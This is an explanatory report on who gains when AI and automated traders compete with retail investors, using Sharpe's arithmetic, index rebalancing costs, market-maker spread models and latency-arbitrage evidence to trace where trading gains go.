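# Who captures the returns when AI traders outcompete human retail investors

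## What are AI traders and small investors competing for?

Retail investors are people who invest their own money through a broker, a firm that finds someone to take the other side of a customer's order. When they trade shares, options and other securities, they deal, usually without knowing it, with professional firms whose computers choose what to buy and sell and at what price. Programs have done this work for decades. Older programs followed rules written by people, but many now learn from data, and since 2025 language models like those behind ChatGPT have also begun to read the news, weigh it and place orders. If machines trade better than people, money moves from those people to the firms running the machines, which pass it on to owners, employees, suppliers and tax offices. But "returns" can mean two different kinds of income, and machines compete with people for only one of them.

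### The market return and trading gains

The market return is what all the holders of a market earn together from dividends (the cash that companies pay their shareholders) and rising prices. Anyone can earn it through an index fund, without having to outwit other traders. The fund holds every share on a list in proportion to its market value, so a person who buys it and keeps it gets the return on the whole list, less a small fee. The Dow Jones U.S. Total Market Index, which covers nearly all the shares that trade on American exchanges, rose 15.6% in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). An investor who started the year with $10,000 in a fund that tracked the index would have finished with about $11,560, before dividends and fees.

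A trading gain is what a trader earns above or below the market return, at other traders' expense or to their benefit. Suppose a man began 2025 with the same $10,000, picked his own shares and ended the year with $11,000, again leaving dividends aside. He made a profit of $1,000, but his trading gain was minus $560, because he would have had $560 more if he had held the market. An investor can also lose money and have a positive trading gain: the same index fell 5.2% in the first quarter of 2025, so someone who lost only 2% in those three months had a trading gain of about 3%. Before costs, the trading gains of everyone in a market add up to zero (with some qualifications), which is why traders have to compete for them.

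The market return goes to whoever holds the shares. In the second quarter of 2026, the value of the shares that American households held directly and through funds rose by $10.7 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). Firms that trade all day receive very little of this because they hold few shares for long. Brokers and dealers, a category in the Fed's tables that includes many firms that trade by computer, held $141 billion of shares at the end of 2025, about an eighth of one percent of the $111 trillion total. Hedge funds fall outside this category and often hold shares for months, so they collect some market return as well as any trading gains. But a firm that ends most days holding almost no shares has to make its money from trading.

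Some markets offer no market return. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price before a fixed date, and the seller pays whatever the buyer makes on it. Option traders therefore cannot rely on the general growth of the economy as shareholders can.

### Investors, market makers and orders

Retail investors range from a nurse who buys ten Nvidia shares on a phone to a retired executive with several million dollars in a brokerage account. The equivalent category in Indian statistics, "individual traders," also combines the wealthy with everyone else.

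A passive investor holds every security in proportion to its market value, usually through an index fund. *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia made up 7.58% of the SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust, an index fund whose shares trade on an exchange. A saver who put $1,000 into the fund therefore owned about $76 of Nvidia without having formed any opinion of the company. This saver is not quite passive, because the S&P 500 leaves out small and mid-size companies. A fund that covers the whole market comes closer.

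An active investor is anyone whose holdings differ from the market's proportions. A hedge fund manager is one, and so is the nurse if the ten Nvidia shares are all she owns. The definition doesn't depend on how often someone trades. A man who bought shares in GameStop, the video-game retailer that became a craze among small investors in 2021, and has held them since is still an active investor.

When any of these people trades, the other side is very often a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. If a market maker offers to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, and nobody else offers a better price, the two-cent gap is the spread.

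A customer who wants 100 shares can choose between two main types of order:

- A market order goes through at once at the going price. Here the customer pays $20.02 a share, or $2,002 in all.
- A limit order waits for a stated price. A customer who sets a limit of $19.95 pays at most $1,995, but gets no shares at all unless the price comes down that far.

If another customer sells 100 shares at the same moment with a market order, the market maker buys them for $2,000, resells them for $2,002 and keeps $2. Each customer has given up $1 relative to the midpoint price of $20.01. The $2 is a trading gain, though the customers may reasonably see it as the price of a service, since neither had to wait for the other. The market maker can also lose money. If the price drops to $19.90 before it resells the shares, it loses $10, as much as it earns from five such pairs of trades. Market makers therefore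 spend heavily on predicting short-term price moves.

### Three kinds of machine

Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a program places the orders, whether or not the program learns. Much of this trading is not AI in any useful sense.

The oldest trading programs follow fixed rules. A pension fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares without alarming other traders may use a program that sells 100 every few seconds. Another program might watch two exchanges and buy a share on one whenever it sells for more on the other. A person wrote the rule, and the program applies it the same way in a crash as on a quiet afternoon. Such programs were common enough in the 1980s that the official inquiry into the American stock market crash of October 1987 examined their role.

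A firm trains a prediction model on years of past prices, orders and news. It chooses something to predict, such as how far a share's price will move in the next ten seconds, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the past data as well as possible. Other software then acts on the predictions. For example, a market maker whose model predicts a rise of half a cent might raise its buy and sell quotes a little to avoid selling too cheaply. Because patterns fade once other firms find them, the firm has to keep retraining the model. Hedge funds were fitting statistical models to prices in the 1980s, and the large neural networks of the past decade extend that practice with far more data and computing power.

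Agents built on language models are a new kind of AI trader, dating from 2025 and 2026. Unlike a prediction model, which takes in numbers and returns a number, an agent can read a company's report to its shareholders, the transcript of a call with analysts and a plain-language instruction from its user. It works through them in steps, looking up prices or running calculations as it goes, and then sends an order. This takes seconds or minutes, while market makers' programs react in millionths of a second, so an agent can't beat them to a price that is about to change. It can compete in judging written information, which used to be the work of human analysts.

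The first AI tools that brokers gave small investors mostly helped them choose trades rather than place them. Robinhood, an American broker with many young customers, unveiled an assistant called Cortex in March 2025. Bloomberg's *AI in retail investing set to shake up stock market* (2025) described it as a tool that summarizes what affects a share's price and helps customers find trades that suit their tolerance for risk. In June 2025, a small investor who already discussed strategies with a chatbot told Bloomberg that a trading agent that kept his information and coached him would be "the next level". Customers can now use agents that trade for them in their own accounts.

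Here, "AI trader" means a prediction model or a language-model agent that trades, but not a program that only follows fixed rules. A single firm may run all three kinds at once, for example by using a learned model to set the price and a fixed rule to cap the size of each order. Exchange records may show that a program sent an order, but they hardly ever show how it reached its decision. Evidence about "algorithms" therefore often covers a mixture of these programs, and the share that was AI depends on the year and the market.

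### Where the money could go

When a machine makes a trading gain, the firm that runs it seldom keeps the whole sum. A proprietary trading firm, which trades with its own capital and keeps the profit, still has to pay for people, data, computers and access to exchanges before its owners see anything. A hedge fund trades mostly with clients' money and owes them the gains after its fees. The possible recipients, with the route by which money would reach each, are these:

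| Party | Route |
|---|---|
| Owners of trading firms | Whatever profit remains after costs and tax |
| Staff of trading firms and funds | Salaries, and bonuses that rise with trading profits |
| Clients of hedge funds and other active funds | The fund's gains, less the manager's fees |
| Brokers | Commissions, interest on customers' idle cash, and payments from the firms that fill customers' orders |
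| Exchanges and data sellers | Fees on each trade, and subscriptions to price feeds and other data |
| AI companies | Fees for the use of their models, from professional firms and from small investors |
| Tax authorities | Taxes on profits and pay, and in some countries a tax on each trade |
| Investors who never trade | Lower costs inside the funds they own, if competition between machines narrows the spread |

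Exchanges, data sellers and AI companies collect fees whether their customers make or lose money, so they would earn more from a technology that increased trading even if it didn't improve anyone's results. The table includes investors who never trade because the funds that hold their savings do. An index fund has to buy shares when new money comes in and sell when savers withdraw, and it pays the spread each time.

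One person can also belong to several of these groups at once. A teacher might lose $50 to a market maker in her brokerage account, own an index fund that trades more cheaply because market makers compete, and belong to a pension plan that invests in a hedge fund.

### How much of the market households own

At the end of June 2026, American households held $74.0 trillion of shares, directly and through funds, by the Federal Reserve's count, which includes nonprofit organizations. Ehsan reports that households held $52.12 trillion directly and $21.91 trillion indirectly, out of a total of $123.69 trillion. Direct holdings were 42.1% of that total, their highest share since the end of 1998, and direct and indirect holdings together were about 60%.

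These percentages are rough. The total covers companies the public cannot buy into, including $13.2 trillion of closely held businesses at the end of 2025, many of them family firms. The Fed also treats ETF shares like any other shares and limits "indirect" holdings to mutual funds, certain workplace retirement plans and life insurance products, so a saver whose only investment is an S&P 500 ETF counts as a direct owner even if she has never picked a stock. Goldman Sachs counts ETFs separately. *美國散戶交易量驟降 高盛：家庭購股需求成股市穩定力量* (吳, 2026) reported in October that the bank estimates households hold about $65 trillion: $41 trillion directly, $10 trillion in mutual funds, $10 trillion in retirement accounts and $5 trillion in ETFs, with rounding. Barclays estimated in 2025 that roughly 25% of the market was owned directly and over 60% indirectly, but Bloomberg reported that it counted individual retirement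 accounts as indirect. The Fed, Goldman and Barclays all put the household share at more than half of the market or close to it.

*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports from the Fed's latest survey of family wealth that only 19.0% of families held individual shares in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. Nearly six in ten households own shares when funds are included, according to *The United States at 250* by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. The richest 10% of households own about 87% of all household stock wealth, according to Fed data cited in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), and the richest 1% own 47%, by Goldman's figures.

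Households' share of stock ownership is much larger than their share of trading. Goldman estimated in October 2026 that individuals accounted for about 9% of US share trading volume, down from 15% in late 2025. Ehsan points out that their holdings still grew, because payroll deductions continue to fund share purchases in retirement accounts regardless of investor sentiment.

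## Must one trader's gain be another's loss?

Trading gains and losses have to cancel out before costs. The American economist William Sharpe proved this in a three-page article, using only a definition of passive and active investors and simple arithmetic. His proof limits how much AI traders can gain and at whose expense, although it doesn't cover every case.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, starts by choosing a market, such as the shares in the S&P 500, and a period of any length. Everyone who holds shares in that market is either passive or active, so:

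market return = (passive share of the money × passive return) + (active share of the money × active return)

Passive investors hold the same shares as the market in the same proportions, so they earn the market return. Suppose that return is 8% and passive investors own half the market. Since their half and the whole market both earn 8%, the other half must earn 8% too. The average actively managed dollar therefore earns the same as the average passively managed dollar before costs.

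Before costs, the average active dollar earns the same return as the average passive dollar. Active investors pay for research and spend more on trading because they trade more often, so after costs their average dollar earns less. This is true in booms and crashes, regardless of how skilled investors are.

The result applies to the average dollar, not the average investor, so a fund with $1 billion counts as much as 100,000 people with $10,000 each. Many individuals can beat the market in a given year, and so can a whole class of professionals, as long as other active investors fall behind by the same total dollar amount.

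Better forecasting can change who gets the trading gains, but it can't make them add up to more than zero. If every active investor used an equally good AI model, together they would earn the market return minus what they paid for the models.

### A market worth $100

Suppose a market is worth $100 and returns 8% in a year, or $8. Passive investors hold $50 of it, AI traders $10, retail investors $15 and other active investors $25. The AI traders beat the market by 6 percentage points, so they earn 14%, or $1.40. The market return alone would have given them $0.80, so their trading gain is $0.60.

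Passive investors still earn 8%, or $4. That leaves $2.60 for the other $40 of active money, $0.60 less than the $3.20 it would have earned at the market return. The arithmetic doesn't determine how this shortfall is split among the investors holding that money. The table shows two possibilities.

| Investors | Holdings | Return if all other active investors share the shortfall equally | Return if retail investors bear all of it |
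|---|---|---|---|
| Passive investors | $50 | 8% | 8% |
| AI traders | $10 | 14% | 14% |
| Retail investors | $15 | 6.5% | 4% |
| Other active investors | $25 | 6.5% | 8% |
| Whole market | $100 | 8% | 8% |

In the last column, retail investors lag the market by 4 points and still make money.

Costs lower all these figures. If active investors spend 1% of their holdings on research and trading and passive investors spend 0.1%, passive investors keep a 7.9% return and active investors as a group keep 7%. The AI traders keep 13%, well above the index fund's return, even though active investors as a group earn less than the fund.

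Now suppose another $10 moves from index funds into AI trading, so that AI traders hold $20. If the other active investors make no more mistakes than before, there is still only $0.60 to win. The AI traders' edge halves, from 6 points to 3, and the owners of the first $10 now collect $0.30 instead of $0.60. The investors on the losing side are no worse off than before. The total gain would grow with the capital only if the AI traders found new mistakes to exploit with the added money.

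Professional investors may already have faced this problem. French (2008) found in *The Cost of Active Investing* that the share of the American market held directly by individuals fell from 47.9% in 1980 to 21.5% in 2007. He reasoned that more and more professionals were competing for a shrinking pool of retail mistakes. The Federal Reserve's figure for mid-2026 is higher, at 42.1%, but it includes family firms, nonprofit organizations and ETF shares, which French excluded, so it doesn't show that the trend has reversed.

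### Who can be on the losing side

Sharpe recognized that professionals as a group could beat the market, even after costs, if individual investors did badly enough to cover both those costs and the professionals' gains. But the losers could also be institutions. Pension funds buy and sell bonds to match the pensions they owe, and central banks trade currencies to steer an economy. Both may accept a poor price to meet these goals, and a well-informed trader can profit from them year after year. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, gives these examples and points out that Sharpe's definition puts all such investors in the active group, where their losses cancel the winners' gains. An AI trader's profit therefore doesn't prove that a retail investor lost. Only records of who traded with whom, or of how each group fared, can show that.

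The losers may also find their losses hard to notice, because a large gain for one trader can be a tiny loss for each of many others. French looked at people who invested in 2007 through funds of hedge funds, which spread their clients' money over several hedge funds and charge a second layer of fees. The two layers of fees came to 6.48% of assets. For these clients to match the market after fees, hedge funds had to take $29.7 billion from other investors in American shares. Spread over the rest of a $16.5 trillion market, that would have lowered everyone else's return by about 0.18 percentage points, or by about 0.22 if passive investors bore none of the loss.

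Market makers don't fit neatly into the table, because a firm that ends the day with no shares has no holdings from which to calculate a percentage. Sharpe counts their earnings as a trading cost, which passive investors also pay whenever they trade.

### When index funds have to trade

The answer depends partly on how often passive investors trade. Sharpe assumed in a footnote that they buy before the period begins and sell after it ends. He added that when passive investors do trade during the period, active investors may gain by charging them for taking the other side. Pedersen, a professor and a principal at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that sells active management, centered his objection on this footnote.

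"Passive" can mean holding everything in market proportions or never trading. An investor can't do both for long, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join and leave exchanges. Pedersen calculated that an investor who bought every American share in 1926 and never traded again would have owned a portfolio worth only about 60% of the market ten years later. Keeping up with the market between 1926 and 2015 required annual turnover averaging 7.6% of the value of American shares, including 2.4% for events such as mergers that may need no trade. For bonds, which mature and need replacing, annual turnover was around 20%.

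Passive investors can lose on these trades in several ways. When a company first sells shares to the public, the offer price is on average too low. Informed investors ask for many shares in the underpriced offerings and none in the overpriced ones, so an index fund that asks for its share of every offering gets too few of the underpriced shares and its full portion of the overpriced ones. It must then buy the rest of the shares it needs on the exchange, after the price has jumped. Changes to an index cause a similar problem, because other traders can see which shares the funds will need and buy them first.

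In September 2026, for example, a quarterly index formula required index funds to buy more shares of the rocket company SpaceX, as Ehsan reported in *Index Funds Are Being Forced to Buy SpaceX* (2026). When the carmaker Tesla joined the S&P 500, the SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust had to cut its existing holdings by 1.6% to make room, Harvard Business School finance researcher Marco Sammon said in the Rational Reminder podcast episode *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*

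Pedersen put the cost of missing out on cheap new listings at about 0.18% a year, and the cost of later share sales by listed companies at about 0.06%. He cited an estimated cost to index funds of 0.21% to 0.28% a year for the S&P 500 and 0.38% to 0.77% for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. The index fund figures use data from 1990 to 2005, and one part of that cost has since shrunk. Greenwood and Sammon (2024) found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that shares dropped from the S&P 500 in the 1990s fell sharply in price, but that the average effect of being dropped was only 0.1% between 2010 and 2020. They found a similar decline for other index families.

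More recent work nevertheless finds a larger total. Sammon and John Shim, in a 2026 article whose abstract appears on the website of the investment firm Alpha Architect, estimate that rebalancing costs value-weighted indexes 0.46% to 0.69% a year. This is mainly because companies tend to issue shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low, so index funds, on the other side of these trades, buy high and sell low. In their simulations, indexes that respond more slowly to issuance and buybacks save about 0.50% a year, roughly ten times what an index fund charges. In an earlier draft, which Alpha Architect also summarized, moving from quarterly to yearly rebalancing added an average of 0.25% a year between 1981 and 2023, but the result for individual decades ranged from a loss of 0.02% to a gain of 0.51%.

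French had looked for such a loss and found none. Vanguard's Total Stock Market Index fund trailed the American market by about 0.25% a year from 1992 to September 2006, and its fees and cash holdings accounted for all of that. But French compared the fund with a market index, whose returns are calculated as if it made the same purchases at the same prices. A fund that copies its index perfectly still shares in whatever the index loses by buying high and selling low. French's test shows that index funds follow their indexes well, which Sammon and Shim don't dispute.

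In the $100 market, a cost of 0.5% would take $0.25 from passive investors and reduce their return to 7.5%. If AI traders collected all of it, they would need only $0.35 from other active investors to make their $0.60, and those investors would lag by about 0.9 points instead of 1.5. Sharpe's equality would no longer hold, and passive investors would be paying part of the AI traders' gain.

Traders probably don't collect all of it, though. Sammon and Shim argue that much of the benefit goes to companies that sell their own shares at high prices, and so to the shareholders who didn't buy. A fund can also lose without AI on the other side of the trade. Index providers announce many of the changes in advance, so traders can buy before the funds do by following a fixed rule.

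Other savers face a comparable cost. Many pension funds keep fixed proportions of shares and bonds, so they sell shares after share prices rise. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, found that when funds hold too much in shares, their selling lowers share returns by 0.17% over the next day. They estimate that this costs investors about $16 billion a year, or $200 per American household. Workers with pensions may bear this cost even if they have never opened a brokerage account.

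### Why options are different from shares

All of this applies to shares, where there is a market return to divide. With an option, whatever one side receives, the other side pays. Suppose Ana pays Ben $3 for the right to buy a share from him at $50 next month. If the share ends the month at $58, she buys it for $50 and sells it for $58, which leaves her $5 ahead after subtracting the $3, and Ben $5 behind. If the share ends at $49, Ana doesn't use her right, and Ben keeps her $3. Their results add up to zero at any share price, so if a broker and an exchange together charge each of them 10 cents, Ana and Ben jointly lose 20 cents.

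Futures, which commit both sides to a trade at a fixed price on a later date, work the same way. Shares are different because they are stakes in a company. If a share rises from $50 to $54 and pays a dividend of $1, each holder gains $5 per share, and no other investor has to lose $5. The gain comes from the company's earnings and from what people now expect it to earn.

For every option that one person holds, another person owes one, so an index fund of the whole options market would net out to nothing. The benchmark for an option trader is therefore zero, before costs. In the $100 share market, retail investors who lost $0.60 to AI traders still finished the year with a 4% profit. In an options market, the same transfer would leave them with $0.60 less than they started with. This also makes trading records easier to interpret, because whatever India's individual traders lost on derivatives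 (options and futures) went to other traders or to costs.

A trade that is zero-sum in money can still be useful. Ben may already own the share he promised to sell, in which case he gives up part of its rise in exchange for $3. A farmer who loses money on a futures contract because the price of wheat rose also has wheat that is worth more. But someone who buys options only to make money, and has no better information than the seller, should expect to lose the trading costs.

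### What investors have spent trying to win

To estimate what investors collectively spend trying to beat the market, French added up what they paid to own American shares between 1980 and 2006. The total included fund fees, the management costs of pension funds and other institutions, hedge fund fees and trading costs. French then subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had invested passively. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's total value each year. In 2006 it was $101.8 billion, more than $330 for every person in the United States.

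The cost of trading fell from 0.55% of the market's value in 1980 to 0.21% in 2006, even though people traded far more. Investors as a group kept little of the saving, because money that had gone to brokers and market makers went to fund managers instead. Mutual fund fees rose from 0.11% of the market's value to 0.32% as households moved out of individual shares and into funds, and hedge fund fees rose from almost nothing to 0.13%. The total cost of trying to beat the market stayed between 0.61% and 0.74% every year after 1990.

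The estimate stops before the 2008 financial crisis and long before language models. It also leaves out the profits investors make from one another, since French was counting what investors as a whole spend. But if AI makes research and trading cheaper, investors may spend the savings on another kind of manager, as they did in the period French studied.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, regularly counts how many active funds trail a matching index. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The share was 79% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026).

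The improvement in 2026 is weak evidence that managers, or their software, became more skillful. Shares of small companies beat the S&P 500 by 14 points in those six months, so a "large-company" fund that held a few of them did better without picking the right large companies. Sharpe had warned against comparing a fund with a market when the fund owns assets outside it. Managers did better in some other areas, with only 38% of emerging-market funds and 42% of general investment-grade bond funds trailing their indexes, but 77% of government bond funds trailed theirs.

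These figures count funds, while Sharpe's result concerns dollars. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Mid-Year 2026* (2026) reports returns both ways for global share funds priced in euros. In the first half of 2026, the index returned 12.4%, the average fund 10.3%, and the average dollar in those funds 11.7%. Measured in Sharpe's way, the gap shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.7, which is still a lot for half a year.

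Fees can't explain all of the underperformance. In 2025, 67% of institutional accounts invested in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 before fees, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*. Other active investors may have been taking money from these managers. Another possible explanation is that most managers held less than the index did of the few giant companies that produced much of its return. Pedersen cites an older study in which managers working for institutions beat their benchmarks by 0.86% a year before fees and 0.42% after them. That study measures the size of gains over a longer period, while the scorecard counts how many accounts trailed the index in one year.

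Active funds are less likely to beat passive ones over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports a count by the fund-rating company Morningstar, in which three-quarters of active funds trailed comparable passive ones over the ten years to June 2026. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, only 5% survived the decade and beat their passive counterparts. These figures cover the funds that ordinary savers buy and leave out hedge funds and firms that trade with their own money, so a very profitable group of AI traders could exist without affecting them. If such a group exists, the people who own ordinary active funds are mostly not sharing in its gains.

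### Who pays for accurate prices

Even if the average active dollar must lose after costs, index funds depend on other people's research. Pedersen describes what would happen if everyone bought an index fund. Any company could sell shares at any price, because nobody would check whether the price made sense. After a boom in worthless companies, investors would leave, and good companies would be unable to raise money either.

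*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) gives the general argument. If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything by doing research, and people would stop. Prices would then reflect no research, and the first person to start again could make a great deal of money. Neither situation can last, so prices must be wrong by just enough, on average, to pay for the work of correcting them.

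Their model makes "just enough" precise. Some traders pay a cost, *c*, to learn something about what a share will pay. Others look only at the price, which gives them a blurred version of the same information. It stays blurred because the supply of shares also moves at random, and an outsider can't tell whether good news or a shortage has raised the price. Traders dislike risk to a degree *a*. As long as some traders choose to pay and others don't, both groups must be equally well off, which requires that:

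uncertainty of those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty of those who paid = e^(2ac)

Uncertainty here is the variance of the share's payoff, a standard measure of how far the payoff might be from its expected value, and e is about 2.718. If *a* times *c* is 0.05, people who see only the price face about 10.5% more variance than people who did the research. If research cost half as much, the gap would fall to about 5%.

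In this model, AI that can read a thousand company reports for a few dollars lowers *c*, the cost of becoming informed. More traders become informed, prices become more accurate, and each informed trader's advantage over everyone else falls along with that cost. AI that gives better information at the same cost also makes prices more accurate, but the number of informed traders could rise or fall, since people who only look at prices benefit too.

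Greater randomness in the supply of shares makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, until prices are as accurate as before. Small investors who trade on a whim may have a similar effect, although the model doesn't include them. If so, a trading craze would support more professional firms without making prices more accurate.

The model assumes that every informed trader is too small to move the price and ignores what its own orders reveal. This assumption matters a great deal for AI, because a firm with an AI model that nobody else can match might trade slowly and in small pieces to keep others from learning what it knows. Cheap research that everyone can buy should shrink the payment to informed traders, but a lasting lead held by a few firms need not. How such firms keep the value of their skill instead of passing it to clients is a separate question.

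Better prices help people who never trade. They help index funds, which have to buy new shares at whatever price the market sets, and companies that need to raise money. In Pedersen's example, a drug company wants to build a factory. Investors will pay more for its new shares if they trust the price and know that they can sell later. Without that confidence, the company may never build the factory. If it does, people who need the medicine benefit from the traders' work.

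That doesn't show that more spending on research is always worthwhile. Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more accurate prices are good for society. French called accurate prices an externality, meaning that each investor pays the full cost of improving them but gets only a small part of the benefit. He offered no view on whether investors spend too much or too little on accuracy. Faster trading is probably worth less to the public than deeper research. A drug company plans its factory over years, so it doesn't matter to the plan whether the share price absorbed some news in one second or ten. That difference can account for the entire profit of the firm that trades first.

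The growth of index funds works in the opposite direction. Hamacher's review of the research, *Powering Past "Peak Passive"?* (2024), found that more passive investing is associated with less accurate prices, though other things affect accuracy too. Cheap AI research could be one of them, replacing some of the work of human analysts who lose their jobs when savers move to index funds. Those savers would then benefit from more accurate prices without paying for the research.

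## How do automated traders profit from small investors' orders?

Automated traders profit from small investors by trading at prices that favor the machine, either directly with the investor or through other traders in between. They can get such prices in several ways, and competition among them returns the money to investors in some cases but not in others. Most of the measured evidence covers fast programs that may or may not learn from data. Almost everything economists know about traders that do learn comes from simulations and theory.

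### Earning the spread

A market maker that buys a share at $20.00 and sells it at $20.02 earns a two-cent spread, but it can lose money to customers who know more than it does. If a customer buys at $20.02 after learning that the share is worth $21, the market maker loses 98 cents. Economists call this kind of loss adverse selection. In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed that adverse selection can produce a spread even if the market maker has no other costs and makes no profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the spread in their model as compensation for trading with better-informed people.

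Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction *m* of traders know which, and they buy if it is worth $101 and sell if it is worth $99. The others buy or sell at random, perhaps because they have just been paid or need cash. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart.

If the share is worth $101, the informed traders buy and so do half of the others, so the chance that the next order is a buy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If the share is worth $99, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. Since both values were equally likely to start with, a buy order raises the probability that the share is worth $101 from 1/2 to (1 + *m*)/2. The market maker breaks even if it sells at the share's expected value after a buy order:

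101 × (1 + *m*)/2 + 99 × (1 − *m*)/2 = 100 + *m*

By the same reasoning, it breaks even buying at 100 − *m*. When 10% of traders are informed, it sells at $100.10 and buys at $99.90. Competition pushes quotes toward these prices, because a rival could undercut any wider spread and still make money.

Over 100 trades of one share each, the 10 informed traders gain 90 cents apiece, or $9 in all. The 90 uninformed traders lose 10 cents apiece, also $9 in all. The market maker breaks even, passing the uninformed traders' losses on to the informed traders.

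The quotes also move after each trade. After a buy order raises the chance of $101 to 55%, the break-even prices become $100.00 and about $100.20. Traders call this movement price impact.

Better forecasts can widen or narrow the spread, depending on who has them. If AI raises the informed share of traders from 10% to 20%, the spread doubles to 40 cents and each uninformed trader loses 20 cents. If the informed share stays at 10% but all market makers have a model that correctly puts the chance of $101 at 75%, they break even by buying at about $100.42 and selling at about $100.57, and the spread shrinks from 20 cents to 15. If only one firm had this model, it would have no reason to offer such good prices, because it could buy shares worth $100.50 on average from its rivals at $100.10. Customers therefore benefit from a market maker's forecasts mainly when its competitors forecast about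 as well.

By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which trade in fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most exchanges. Early research that Aldridge reviews found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*). That was before the large neural networks of the past decade, so it is evidence about automation more than AI.

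Small investors seldom have private information, so a market maker would lose less by trading only with them. This is why some firms pay brokers for their customers' orders.

### Racing to reach outdated quotes

Market makers can lose money even when everyone has the same information. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $20.02 when a jump in the futures market makes it worth $20.05. Every firm connected to both markets sees the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a buy order arrives before the cancellation, that firm gets the share for $20.02. Profiting from outdated quotes like this is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

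Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. Aquilina and his co-authors used the power of Britain's financial regulator to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants tried, at almost the same time, to take or cancel quotes in the same share at the same price, and some succeeded while others failed. They estimated the value of winning by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterward.

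Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won more than 80% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races, measured one second later.

Market makers bear the loss first and recover it from everyone who trades by quoting wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%. Extrapolated to share markets worldwide, the total is about $5 billion a year, within a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, but this is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data from one exchange. They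 concluded that the cost matters to large investors but that ordinary households need not worry about it in their savings decisions.

Competition doesn't return this gain to investors. Firms spend the profits on microwave links, specialized chips and engineers because each has to keep getting faster to avoid losing to the others. Adding another fast firm doesn't remove the market maker's loss, so the spread stays wide enough to cover it. The London messages don't show whether the programs learned from data, but speed matters more here than judgment, and many firms build their trading rules directly into hardware.

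One proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders over a short interval and fills them together at a single price, so arriving a millionth of a second earlier gives no advantage. But Aldridge explains that no new price can form between auctions, which slows the market's response to news.

Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang, whose study Aldridge reviews, found that trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and mid-size companies. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities, a market maker that profits from continuous trading, argues for it in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), citing lower spreads and more stable prices. Its argument is compatible with the Taiwanese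 losses because the spread measures the cost of one trade at one moment. A person can pay a narrow spread and still lose by trading more often or by buying just before the price falls.

### Waiting in line

A small investor can avoid paying the spread by using a limit order. In the $99-or-$101 example, an investor who offers to buy at $99.90 does what the market maker does, and breaks even on average if the same mix of people sells to them as to the market maker.

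The investor can lose money by leaving the order unattended. Suppose that one time in 20, the share's value becomes public before anyone has traded with the order. Half of those times the share is worth $99, and a fast trader sells it to the investor for $99.90. The investor loses 90 cents, which averages 2.25 cents across all orders. When the share is worth $101, nobody sells at $99.90, so the investor makes no gain to offset the loss. A program that cancels quickly enough avoids much of this cost.

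Slow traders may still be able to compete with fast firms at posting quotes, according to an extension of the theory behind Aquilina and colleagues' study. Suppose five equally fast firms could each win a $10 prize by sniping a quote. A slow trader who posts the quote loses $10 whenever there is a race. A fast firm that posts it escapes one time in five, so it loses $8 on average, but it also gives up a one-in-five chance of winning the $10, which is worth $2. Posting the quote therefore costs each of them $10 per race, so they can afford to offer the same spread.

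In the London data, traders outside the six leading firms supplied about 58% of the shares traded in races. Supplying shares lost money in races and made a small profit the rest of the time, for the fastest firms and others alike. This is somewhat encouraging for patient traders, but the data don't isolate individuals, who can't monitor their orders all day as a trading firm's computers do.

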